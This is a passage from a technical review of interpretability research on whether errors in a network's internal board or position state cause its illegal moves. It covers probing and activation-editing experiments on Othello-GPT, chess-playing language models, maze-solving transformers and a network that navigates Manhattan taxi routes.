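The comparison with the probed board is better evidence, but for a different conclusion. If the probe read the board that the model was using, then most of the forced illegal moves were readout failures, because they were illegal on that board. This would not show that the board has no influence on the model's moves, because a model that tracked every piece, used the board for all its moves and always mishandled checks would give the same result.

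The probe may also have read a board that the model did not use. It reads only the last layer, which is followed only by the linear map to the scores, so any board that shaped the move had to do so earlier. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could accurately read the count from the last-layer activations that correspond to the objects, but patching those activations did not affect the answer. Patching the corresponding activations in middle layers changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

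The probe could also miss an error in the model's internal board that arises partway through a move. Chess models of this kind write a move as a starting square followed by a destination, and the probe reads the board only when the previous move is complete. The model chooses the destination one token later, where the probe doesn't read the board.

Results from the models trained together with a probe suggest that a network can represent the board correctly without using that representation to choose moves. When the training set was large, the probes read the board almost perfectly, yet the models were hardly any better at avoiding illegal moves. Training rewarded these models for making the board readable by the probe, and they could do this with a copy of the board that played no part in choosing moves. The 97.7% figure comes from one of these models.

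The probe may also be inaccurate in the games that matter most. The board state oracle searches for positions where the probe is wrong, and it made the readings worse than in ordinary games. *Where World Models Break* (2026) has the same problem with models that predict how objects move, because a probe that is accurate on ordinary states may be inaccurate on states found by searching for failures. It therefore does not try to divide the measured error between model and probe.

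Balogh and Jelasity's third piece of evidence has the same limitation as the last-layer readings. They compared two changes to the last layer's activation, the one that would most improve the probe's reading and the one that would most improve the move prediction, and found them almost perpendicular. This suggests that the last layer stores the board and the move scores separately, but the model could still have computed the scores from the board a few layers earlier.

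The board in the last layer seems to have contributed little to most of the forced errors. The study did not edit any activations, so it cannot show whether a board in the middle layers caused them.

### Detecting rule violations in Othello-GPT

Cao and colleagues looked for signs of illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations. They first estimated how often such moves occur, and report a probability of an illegal move that rises to 7.1% by move 58. It is easy to take this for the risk at move 58 alone. But their appendix defines it as the probability of at least one illegal move so far,

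$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} \bigl(1 - p(t')\bigr)$$

where $p(t')$ is the total probability the network gives to illegal moves at step $t'$. This works out at little more than 0.1% per move. The 7.1% is lower than the 11.5% of sampled games that contained an illegal move, at least partly because it is an average over games that are still legal at that point, and games in which the network was doing badly are more likely to have dropped out.

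They then built two kinds of detector from the activations after layer 5. One was a linear probe that classified a move as legal or illegal, with 89% accuracy on held-out games. The other needed no labelled examples. It used the distance between the activations at consecutive moves,

$$d_t = \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert$$

which tended to be unusually short after an illegal move. To score a move, they compared these distances over the four steps before it with those over the four steps from it onwards. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Taking the distance in the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, raised this to about 75%.

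These results do not show that the network's own errors leave a detectable trace, because the researchers tested both detectors on illegal moves that they had put into the input. They replaced a single move in each legal game with an illegal one and left the rest of the game unchanged. They did not score the detectors on the genuine violations in their sampled games.

Both detectors also use activations from too late in the game to test whether the internal error comes before the output error. They use the activation at the illegal move, which the network computes only after receiving that move as input, and the distance score needs three further moves as well. The state that could have caused the move is the one at the previous position, where the network was still computing its prediction. Such a detector can identify an illegal move in a game record, but it cannot show that the network's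 internal board state was wrong beforehand.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in whether they cause the wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected wrong values that the researchers had inserted into a language model's reasoning. Replacing the wrong value cut the share of cases the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the answers did not improve in proportion. The probe was therefore good at detecting the planted errors, but those errors were not always what made the answers wrong.

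### When the truth and the wrong answer are both decodable

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan found that probes can read both the right answer and the model's wrong one from the same activations. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, add pairs of three-digit numbers. It got only about 1% of the sums wrong, nearly always in the hundreds digit, so they assembled 800 sums with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They trained one set of probes to predict the true hundreds digit and another to predict the digit the model was about to write. Both sets read the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer.

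In the last layers, the best probes for the correct digit and the best probes for the model's output digit were both more than 90% accurate. The two digits are the same on sums the model got right, so these averages could hide poor performance on the errors. But even if all of a probe's mistakes fell on the half of the sums that the model got wrong, a probe with 90% overall accuracy would be right on 80% of that half. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan could therefore decode both the correct digit and the wrong digit the model was about to output from most failing runs. An experimenter with only the correct-digit probe would call these runs readout failures, and one with only the output-digit probe might call them state errors.

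The probe for the true digit might have been doing the addition itself. In layer 5, probes could already read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the true answer became decodable only in much deeper layers. If the probe could add, it should have succeeded earlier. This is reasonable evidence that the deeper layers contribute something, although a probe trained on 560 examples might also need the numbers in a more convenient form before it could add them. The researchers think the probe is refining partial, noisy information about the result rather than reading a clean representation of it.

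Comparing the two readings still detected errors well. More than 90% of the time, the best detectors correctly predicted whether the model would be right. One of them, applied to the steps of word problems, flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong ones.

The coming answer can also distort a probe that is meant to read the state. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a related problem in written reasoning, where a probe may track what the model is about to write rather than the answer it will finally reach. In Othello-GPT, a probe might read D5 as white because a late activation contains a high score for B5, which would usually go with a white disc on D5 in the legal games used for training. The output error would then have caused the apparent state error. Readings from earlier layers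 are less exposed to this problem because the move scores have not yet formed.

A correct reading near the output is no safer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the final activation equal $Z$. The scores for the two answers are

$$S = (0,\; Z - 2)$$

The second score is −2 or −1, so the first is always higher and the model always answers 0. Whenever this answer is wrong, a probe on the activation correctly reads 1. $Z$ can still be recovered exactly from the second score, so the model's last step did not discard the information.

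This matters for the failed binding trials on which Ravulapalli and colleagues could often decode the correct pairing. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest training another decoder on the scores alone and comparing it with the probe. They tried this on 193 wrong answers from the fully trained language model Pythia-1.4B and detected no advantage for the activations. Their sample was small, with only 20 training examples per answer, so they could have missed a modest advantage.

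## Injecting a false board into Othello, chess and maze models

Probe readings alone cannot show that a wrong internal board leads to illegal moves. Since 2022, several groups have therefore run similar experiments on Othello, chess and maze models. They write a false board into a network that was playing legally, then check whether its new moves fit the false board.

### One edit, step by step

The experimenter takes a clean run and picks a square to change. In the earlier position after black's C5, with white to move, black has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, and white has only E4. If the experimenter picks D5, the altered board has a white disc on D5 and every other square stays the same.

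An ordinary Othello program then lists the legal moves on both boards. On the true board, white has to trap black discs between the new disc and E4. It can do this at C4 (trapping D4), C6 (trapping D5) and E6 (trapping E5). On the altered board, C4 and E6 are still legal, but C6 is not, because the neighbouring disc on D5 is now white. The white disc on D5 also makes B5 (trapping C5), D3 (trapping D4) and F5 (trapping E5) legal.

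| | Legal if D5 is white (false board) | Illegal if D5 is white |
|---|---|---|
| Legal if D5 is black (true board) | C4, E6 | C6 |
| Illegal if D5 is black | B5, D3, F5 | every other square |

The experimenter edits the activations so that they encode D5 as white, runs the remaining layers, and looks up the output in the table. If the network outputs B5, D3 or F5, it has made a move that is illegal on the true board but legal on the false one, as a state error should cause it to do. A move that is illegal on both boards suggests that the edit damaged the network. C4 and E6 are uninformative because they are legal on both boards. A fall in the probability of C6 would also show that the network is following the false board, although avoiding a legal move is not an error.

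Li and colleagues turned this comparison into a score. Let $L(b')$ be the set of legal moves on the altered board $b'$, and let $N$ be their number. Let $T_N$ be the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves after the edit. The score counts the mismatches in both directions:

$$E = |T_N \setminus L(b')| + |L(b') \setminus T_N|$$

In the example, $N$ is 5. A perfect edit makes B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5 the top five moves, so $E = 0$. Without an edit, the top five would be C4, C6 and E6, followed by two illegal moves. If neither illegal move is B5, D3 or F5, the top five contain three wrong moves and miss three right ones, so $E = 6$. The baseline is the average unedited score over all test cases.

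The two sets always have the same size, so every wrong move in the top $N$ displaces a right one, and $E$ is always even. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the cases contained a mistake.

The score judges moves only against the false board. An edit that only makes C6 illegal can get a perfect score without producing any illegal moves on the true board. A low $E$ therefore shows that the network follows the false board, but not how often this leads to real errors.

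### Flipping and erasing discs in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 altered boards that can occur in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. The altered board in the example cannot occur, because black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white one. Impossible boards are a demanding test because they cannot have appeared in training, so the network has to apply the rules to the altered board to predict legal moves.

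Each small step of their edit reduced a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the reading of their nonlinear probe $p$ is from the altered board:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(h), b')}{\partial h}$$

They changed only the activation at the latest move, and repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last because later layers would otherwise partly restore the true board. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with a single addition at each layer. They added the linear probe's "mine" vector for a square to turn an opponent's disc there into the mover's own, or the "empty" vector to erase a disc. The table gives the average error in both studies.

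| Edit | Without edit | With edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, board possible in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, board impossible in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: positions after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove the "just flipped" signal | 1.69 | 0.49 |

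In the first four rows, the edited network's top moves matched the false board exactly in at least 94% of cases. The linear edit did as well as the nonlinear one, which suggests that the "mine" and "yours" vectors capture most of what the later layers use.

The last row shows a different kind of edit. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. They subtracted the "flipped" vector for one of these discs and left its colour vectors unchanged. The network then tended to play as though that disc had kept its old colour. This edit is less effective than the others, but it may be the most realistic, because a network that failed to register the capture of D5 would have the same state error as in the running example.

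Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which squares a move depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the network's top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the large falls were almost all on squares that the move needs in order to be legal. If a move traps several discs in a row, only changing the disc nearest the new one caused a large fall, because changing the colour of a disc further along still leaves something to trap. If a move traps discs along two lines, the move is still legal when one line is spoiled. So even when a network's moves depend closely on its internal board, many errors in that board will have no effect on the next move.

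### Where in the network a false board has an effect

A corruption, like a repair, might change the model's answer directly instead of changing its internal board. If adding the vector for a white disc on D5 directly raised the score for B5, edits should work best near the end of the network, where the move scores form.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) took a position with two possible next moves, gave the network the second, and edited one layer to encode the board that the first would have produced. They then compared the resulting logits with those the network gives after the first move. Averaged over 50 games, the two sets of logits were closest when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Editing the last two layers had no visible effect, although a linear probe could read 99.5% of squares correctly there. Li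 and colleagues likewise found that editing only the deepest layers changed what the probe read but left too little computation for the predicted moves to adapt. These results are good evidence that the successful edits work by changing the network's representation of the board.

Hazineh and colleagues also tested smaller networks. One with four layers and a single attention head responded to edits much as the eight-layer network did. One-layer networks did not, even though a linear probe could decode the board from them and the smallest still made legal moves about 95% of the time. They conclude that the one-layer networks do not use the encoded board, but this doesn't quite follow from the failed edits. If the edit changes the output of a network's only layer, only the linear map to the logits comes after it, and edits at the end of the deep network failed too.

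### Deleting chess pieces

The Othello results came from a network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that the same techniques had worked poorly on the version trained on championship games, and suspects that the 132,921 games in that dataset were too few. Karvonen therefore trained two chess networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games people had played online. The networks received each game as text and predicted the next character.

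For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. If the network was about to advance the pawn on c2, for example, the edit subtracted the vector for "my pawn on c2". The game text stayed the same, so the pawn was still on the real board. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked each one against both the real board and the board with the piece removed.

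| Network | Edit | Legal on the true board | Legal with the piece gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | none | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without an edit, about 41% of moves are legal on the false board, mostly because the network still moves the piece that is missing from that board. The edit raises that share to more than 90%. It also raises the share of the 16-layer network's moves that are illegal on the true board from 0.1% to 14.6%. A typical error would be moving the queen to c2, which the deleted pawn still occupies on the true board.

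These rates put a lower limit on how many of the new errors the false board can explain. In the 16-layer network, 8.0% of moves were illegal on the false board. Even if all of those were also illegal on the true board, that would leave

$$14.6 - 8.0 = 6.6$$

moves in every hundred that were illegal on the true board and legal on the false one. So at least 45% of the illegal moves were ones that a missing piece would permit. The true share may be much higher, because some of the 8.0% were probably moves by the deleted piece, which are legal on the true board. Counting the moves that were illegal on both boards would settle it, but Karvonen reports only the separate rates.

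Most of the edited network's moves are still legal on the true board, as expected even from a perfect edit. Removing one of the player's own pieces rules out many moves and allows only a few new ones, such as moves to the emptied square or along a line the piece had blocked. So a low induced error rate in chess is not evidence that the network chooses moves without using its internal board.

In one example, an edit to remove the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's reading. Results also depended on the strength of the edit. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths on each position and looked for one that gave legal moves on the false board, the success rate rose to about 98%. This suggests that many of the earlier failures came from edits that were too weak or too strong, although trying several strengths also gives more chances of a lucky success.

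Editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer network gave results similar to the Othello results. The best middle layer reached 85.5%. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without any edit. Editing the first layer gave 7.7%, far below the unedited figure, so that edit must have damaged the network.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, looked more closely at strength. They trained a 12-layer chess network and deleted the piece it was about to move at each point in the first 25 moves of 500 games. Their edit is

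$$h \leftarrow h + \eta \, \lVert \text{LayerNorm}(h) \rVert \, \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

where $u$ is the negative of the probe's vector for the piece, and LayerNorm is the standard rescaling that a transformer applies to an activation before using it. They tried values of $\eta$ from 0 to 2 and added up the probability that the network gave to legal moves on the board without the piece. In one opening, the unedited network gave 76% of its probability to moving the e4 pawn. After the edit deleted that pawn, 39% went to moving the d2 pawn and 30% to moving the g1 knight.

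With a suitable strength, such as $\eta = 0.3$, the edit succeeded 92% of the time at every move after the first. The suitable range was narrow, though, and changed over the game. Its centre was close to

$$0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

at move $x$, so the best strength starts high and settles near 0.3 within a few moves. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that the range also narrows because the activations carry finer detail later in the game, which a strong edit overwrites.

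If an edit is too strong, an experimenter who checks moves only against the true board will wrongly attribute the resulting illegal moves to the missing piece.

### Opening and closing passages in a maze

In a maze, the state is the set of open connections between neighbouring cells. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text that lists a maze's connections in random order, separated by semicolons, and then gives a start and a target. The network has to output the path between them one cell at a time. They studied two six-layer networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The networks differ mainly in how they encode each token's position in the input.

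A sparse autoencoder trained on the activations after the first layer showed that the networks store the maze at the semicolons that follow each connection. Terry has one feature there for each connection, active only if that connection is in the list. Stan also has a feature for each connection, plus a general one shared by all connections. Earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes may have had little success because a probe's single direction would also disturb Stan's shared feature.

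To add a false connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen it take. To remove a real one, they set its feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 examples and counted an edit as successful if the network then found the right path through the altered maze. If the false connection is a shortcut, that path runs through a wall of the true maze, so a network that follows it makes an output error that the false state explains.

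Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Redundancy could also explain the difference. After a connection's feature is removed, the tokens that name the connection remain in the input, so later layers may be able to recover it from them. A false connection only has to be added in one place. The difference does not extend to Othello, where erasing a disc worked slightly better than flipping one. But erasing a disc means adding an "empty" vector, so it is also an addition.

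Stan's results provide little evidence about this difference. All of its removal edits failed because Stan could not solve the test mazes even before the edit. Those mazes had an extra connection for the edit to remove, which made the input longer than any in Stan's training.

Additions worked in 35% of cases in Stan. Stan fails on a maze with an extra connection when the connection is in the text, but it can sometimes solve the same maze when the experimenters write that connection into the activations of a shorter input. The later layers can therefore handle the extra connection at least some of the time, which suggests that Stan's failures on long inputs begin while it is reading the maze, before it plans a path. Spies and colleagues trace these failures to the way Stan encodes token positions. They did not test the idea directly by writing the correct maze into the activations of a failing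 run.

### Editing several squares, and borrowing another game's probe

The early Othello edits changed one square at a time. A state error the model makes on its own could easily affect more, since one missed capture can leave a whole row of discs in the wrong colour. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, changed several squares of Othello-GPT's board at once.

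An ordinary linear probe needs 192 separate vectors, one for each combination of a square and its three possible contents. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns one short vector $r_s$ for each square and another, $f_c$, for each possible content. A linear map turns the activation into a table $B$, and the probe's score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

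To change the square's content from $c$ to $c'$, they calculated the change that this requires in the table,

$$\Delta B = r_s (f_{c'} - f_c)^\top$$

then converted it into a change in the activation and added it at every layer. For several squares, they added up the changes. This probe was about as accurate as the linear one, at 99%, with 57.5% as many parameters.

They tested both kinds of probe on 1,000 positions, flipping or erasing discs. This time they counted every move with a probability above 1% as one of the network's moves, instead of fixing the number of moves in advance. Both probes brought the errors close to zero, even with several changes at once. The result is somewhat optimistic because they tried ten strengths for each square on every position, and all combinations of strengths when changing several squares. The result shows that some strength usually works, but an experimenter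 repairing an unexplained error would have to choose one without knowing the answer.

Another question is how precisely an edit must match the network's own encoding. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant with different rules. In one variant, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped row. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

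Chawla and colleagues trained a separate probe for each game and used each one to edit the network's board in the other game. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with the game's own probe. For the game with disappearing discs, this held even though the two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction. The network seems to keep one shared board for both games, but the result is also a warning that an edit can succeed without following the exact direction the network uses. Chawla and colleagues added the vectors at all eight layers, at a strength they had not fully tuned, which may have helped the less accurate vectors work.

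Their work on the first variant complicates the two-board score. Many sequences of moves are legal in both standard Othello and the variant that turns over only the outermost discs, but lead to different boards. The network has to infer which game a sequence probably comes from. Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 and steered it on sequences that were legal in both games. Before steering, 48% of the probability on moves legal in only one game went to moves legal only in standard Othello. Steering could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. Steering a different attention head in layer 5 changed nothing.

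Standard Othello and the variant have the same rule for which moves are legal, so a move legal only in the variant would be legal in standard Othello on a false board. But adding a vector for the variant at layer 5 made such moves more likely and barely changed how well a probe could read the variant's board. Switching the circuit off raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. A fault in a circuit like this could therefore cause illegal moves that look like the result of a wrong board, even if the model's internal board is right.

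### From induced errors to natural ones

In the Othello, chess and maze models, injecting a false state produced moves that fitted that state, and in chess Karvonen measured how often the edited networks' moves were illegal on the true board. Errors in the internal state can therefore cause output errors. But none of these studies reports repairing a board error that a network made on its own, so they do not show how many of the illegal moves that unedited networks make are caused by such errors.

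There is good reason to doubt that injected errors resemble natural ones. The experimenters chose squares that affected which moves were legal. Karvonen deleted the piece that was about to move, and Lee and colleagues kept only altered boards with a different set of legal moves. A natural error can fall on any square. Most of the edits also change the activation at several layers in a row, which gives later layers less chance to correct the error.

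Some of Li and colleagues' probe results suggest where natural errors might occur. Their moderately sized probes were less accurate on squares that had just changed, or had stayed the same for many moves, than on squares between those extremes. If this reflects errors in the network's own board and not just the limits of the probe, a more realistic corruption would target a disc that the last move flipped, as the "just flipped" edit does, or one that had stayed the same for many moves.

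Late positions are especially hard to interpret. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. This happened more often as the game went on, even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. They suggest that the network may have simpler ways of finding legal moves when few empty squares are left. The encoded board also becomes less accurate towards the end of the game.

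Yet false boards still changed the network's moves in these late positions, as the table of Othello results shows. The network may work out its moves in more than one way and use the board to refine them. If so, a strong false board could override a simpler method that normally determines the move. That simpler method could also produce an illegal move without any edit, even when the internal board is correct. The success of late-game edits is therefore weak evidence about what causes late-game errors.

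Another of Karvonen's experiments shows why an edit that improves the output is not necessarily a repair. The chess networks also encode the players' skill, because this helps to predict their next moves. When a game began with 20 random moves, a probe nearly always classified the players as weak, which was reasonable given those moves. Karvonen then added a vector for high skill, and the 16-layer network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, although the edit had corrected no mistake about the game so far. Writing in the true contents of a square is a stricter test, because the experimenter knows that the new value is correct.

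The vectors used in these experiments could also repair natural errors. Finding enough of these errors is difficult in Othello, because the network that responds best to edits rarely ranks an illegal move first. The championship version fails far more often but has been difficult to edit. Karvonen's 8-layer chess network may be a better choice because it responds well to edits and makes an illegal move about four times in a thousand. At that rate, 25,000 moves should yield around 100 errors to repair.

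## Restoring the correct position in a model that navigates Manhattan

The Manhattan network makes enough errors of its own to test repairs on. In the test that exposed its illegal turns, 8.5% of rides leave the street map, and Beckmann and colleagues examined 1,681 of these failures. They wrote the taxi's true position into the network's activations during failing rides, and a weakened or false position during rides that were going well.

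### A street map that looked incoherent

Vafa, Chen and colleagues built the network for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) to see whether a transformer could learn a city's layout from directions alone. They reduced Manhattan to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each taxi ride in the training data consists of a pickup point, a dropoff point, a list of moves such as "east, north, north", and a token that marks the end. For this network, they generated 91 million rides by starting at a random intersection and following random streets for up to 100 tokens. The dropoff point is wherever the walk stopped. The network has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its world state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, which a simple program can compute after every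 move.

The network did very well on the usual tests. On unseen rides of the same kind, nearly all its top-ranked moves were legal, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection correctly 99% of the time. The network did much worse on harder tests.

For one of these, Vafa and colleagues drew 6,400 random pairs of start and destination, had the network generate a route for each, and reconstructed a street map from the routes. Their algorithm uses real streets where possible. When a route makes a move for which no street exists, the algorithm adds a false street in that direction and chooses the endpoint that makes the most of the following moves legal. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that faced east, and streets that passed over other streets. About 20% of the routes were invalid, more than the 8.5% above, presumably because the 20% includes rides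 that stopped in the wrong place.

Another test, *sequence compression*, compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The world state is identical, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. It did so for only half of the states, while Othello-GPT passed the equivalent test 98% of the time. Only 51% of the Manhattan network's routes were valid when forced turns made it detour, in the test by Vafa and colleagues described earlier.

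They considered whether the network might have the right map and only make occasional errors. To check, they took correct routes, changed the direction of one random move in as many routes as the network had got wrong, and reconstructed a map from the result. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan. But the control imitates only one kind of error. After the altered move, the route continues from the true next intersection, so a short false street is usually enough to accommodate it. If the network has the taxi's position wrong, it may keep choosing moves that suit some other place, and the false street that best fits those moves could be long and cross several others. An accurate map combined with unreliable position tracking might therefore produce the same tangled map, and Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network has this combination.

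### Overlapping positions and harmless errors

For each intersection $v$, the mean-difference direction $u_v$ is the average activation over visits to $v$, written $c_v$, minus the overall average. At layer 18, matching an activation to the nearest $c_v$ identifies the taxi's position 99.7% of the time on held-out rides.

A separate check of the map used eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Each probe takes the activation during an ordinary ride and predicts the position vector of the intersection the taxi would reach by moving in that probe's direction. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the correct candidate out of 4,516 was the closest to the prediction 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled targets. The network therefore encodes where most streets lead, including streets the taxi doesn't take.

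The position vectors overlap a great deal. There are 4,516 of them in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variance. Researchers call this sharing of dimensions *superposition*. On average, the cosine similarity between an intersection's vector and the closest other vector is 0.668. If an activation contains the true position with strength $s$ and nothing else, the reading for that closest neighbour is already $0.668s$, and the true position leads by only

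$$s - 0.668s = 0.332s$$

At a signal strength of 509, the level to which one of the repairs below raises weak signals, the correct intersection leads by about 169. At a strength of 150 it leads by about 50, so much less noise can put a wrong intersection ahead.

When the network confuses two intersections, its next move is often still legal, because intersections with similar vectors tend to have the same legal moves. For 61% of intersections, the closest other vector belongs to an intersection with exactly the same set of legal moves. Random pairs would match at most about 10% of the time, because no set covers more than about 10% of intersections. Suppose the taxi can go only north or east, and the network confuses its position with another intersection where only north and east are open. The next move will still be legal. It may also be sensible, because the network encodes the direction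 of the destination separately. When Beckmann and colleagues removed that "compass", at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of the longest rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

The network can also recover from a wrong position on its own. It computes the taxi's position partly from the positions it computed at earlier moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the position information from all earlier tokens cut the accuracy of the current reading from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions gave 91.7%, and removing the same number of random dimensions changed nothing. A mistake at one move is therefore only one of several inputs to the next position. On the difficult test rides, the network misplaces the taxi at 1.52% of moves, and the reading is right again within five moves in 67.8% of cases.

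Recovery seems to draw on more of the past than ordinary tracking does. Beckmann and colleagues paired each of 400 mistakes that corrected themselves at the next move with a clean run at the same point in its ride. With only the last three positions available, the reading was right in 43.5% of the recovering runs and 74% of the clean ones. With the full history, both figures are 100%, but only because the researchers selected runs where the reading was right.

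### Swapping one position for another

Before repairing anything, Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the position vectors affect the network's moves at all. They looked for pairs of intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to get there. The taxi starts somewhere else and makes one move to $X$. At that move's token, they remove the vector for $X$ and add the one for $T$ at layer 11:

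$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

The edit succeeds if the network's top-ranked move is the one that leads from $T$ to the destination. It succeeded in 93.0% of 200 scenes. Without the edit, the network never chose that move. With the vectors of random intersections, the network chose that move in 8.0% of scenes.

The researchers chose the layer and the strengths using the same 200 scenes, so 93.0% is probably a little high. A larger test covered 24,877 scenes and 4,202 target intersections. For 94.0% of the targets, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes, and on average the probability of the right move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. Vectors from a linear probe did much worse, with at most 59.0% success, although the probe read the position almost as accurately as the averages did.

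### Making clean rides fail

In natural failures, the true position is weak in the activations and other positions are unusually active. Beckmann and colleagues measured the strength of the true position by projecting the activation onto that intersection's vector, and the noise by projecting it onto the vectors of a fixed sample of 96 intersections. A distant destination seems to be one source of the weakness. In 800 rides, they kept the start and all the moves and changed only the destination, from a place 1 to 5 moves away to one 30 to 69 moves away. The position signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. Changing the destination also makes those moves less probable, which could contribute to the weakening.

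The corruption described earlier, which led to illegal turns on rides that had been going well, copies this pattern. In 700 rides with the taxi correctly located, the researchers capped the position signal at one of four levels, from 300 down to 150, or left it uncapped. They then added random noise of varying size within the dimensions that encode position. For each combination of cap and noise, they recorded the network's top-ranked move and the intersection with the strongest reading.

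Steering the activation towards a specific wrong intersection lets us predict which illegal turns the network should make, unlike adding noise. In 400 clean runs far into a ride, Beckmann and colleagues picked a wrong intersection that was already partly active and pushed the activation towards it at layers 10, 12, 14 and 16. At total strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the activation's length, the top-ranked move became illegal in 18%, 42% and 48% of cases. Every one of those illegal moves was legal at the wrong intersection, just as the errors caused by a false Othello board fit that board. Steering towards the true intersection produced no illegal moves, and steering in a random direction produced them in 12% of cases at the highest strength.

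The runs that stayed legal don't count against the position's influence, since so many intersections share legal moves.

### Types of natural failure and their repairs

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the 1,681 natural failures by what the activations at layer 18 showed just before the illegal move.

| Type | Reading just before the illegal move | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | The strongest position is wrong and has little similarity to the true one | 28.7% |
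| Fatal slip | The strongest position is wrong but has a similar vector | 24.7% |
| Silent slip | The true position is strongest, but a weaker one would permit the illegal move | 23.9% |
| Give-up | A signal that normally makes the network end the ride is active | 16.2% |
| Unlucky draw | Illegal moves had a total probability below 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Unclassified | None of these | 0.5% |

In just over half of the failures, then, the strongest reading was the wrong intersection. An experimenter who looked only at that reading would call the silent slips readout failures, because the probe's answer is correct. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to wrong positions active in the background. Their criterion for this is loose, though. A failure counts as a silent slip if the illegal move would be legal at any of the other intersections among the 13 strongest readings. In these runs, a randomly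 chosen intersection permits the move 32% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 12 random intersections would permit it is about

$$1 - 0.68^{12} \approx 0.99$$

Almost any illegal move would qualify. The most active wrong intersection gives better evidence. The move is legal from that intersection in 55% of silent slips, well above 32%, but many of the slips still have no obvious wrong location to explain the move.

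The repairs help to settle what the readings leave unclear. Beckmann and colleagues made three separate edits at layer 18 of the failing run:

- *Removing the wrong location* subtracts the strongest wrong position, after adjusting its vector so that the subtraction leaves the true position's signal unchanged.
- *Removing noise* clears everything from the 244 position dimensions except the part that belongs to the true position.
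- *Strengthening the true position* raises its signal to 509 wherever it is lower.

For each edit they added up the probability of illegal moves over all the runs, before and after, and calculated the share removed:

$$1 - \frac{\sum P_{\text{illegal}}^{\text{after}}}{\sum P_{\text{illegal}}^{\text{before}}}$$

The controls were random edits of the same size within the position dimensions, perpendicular to the true position. They are stricter than random edits to the whole activation because they disturb the same part of the network's representation as the repair.

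On rides with forced detours, removing noise and strengthening the true position each lowered the probability of illegal moves in full corruptions, fatal slips, silent slips and give-ups, while the random edits removed at most 9% of it. Both edits also worked on all four types of failure in the compression test. The result for silent slips matters most because it suggests that a state can cause an error even when its strongest component is correct. A probe that outputs only the most likely intersection would miss this kind of state error.

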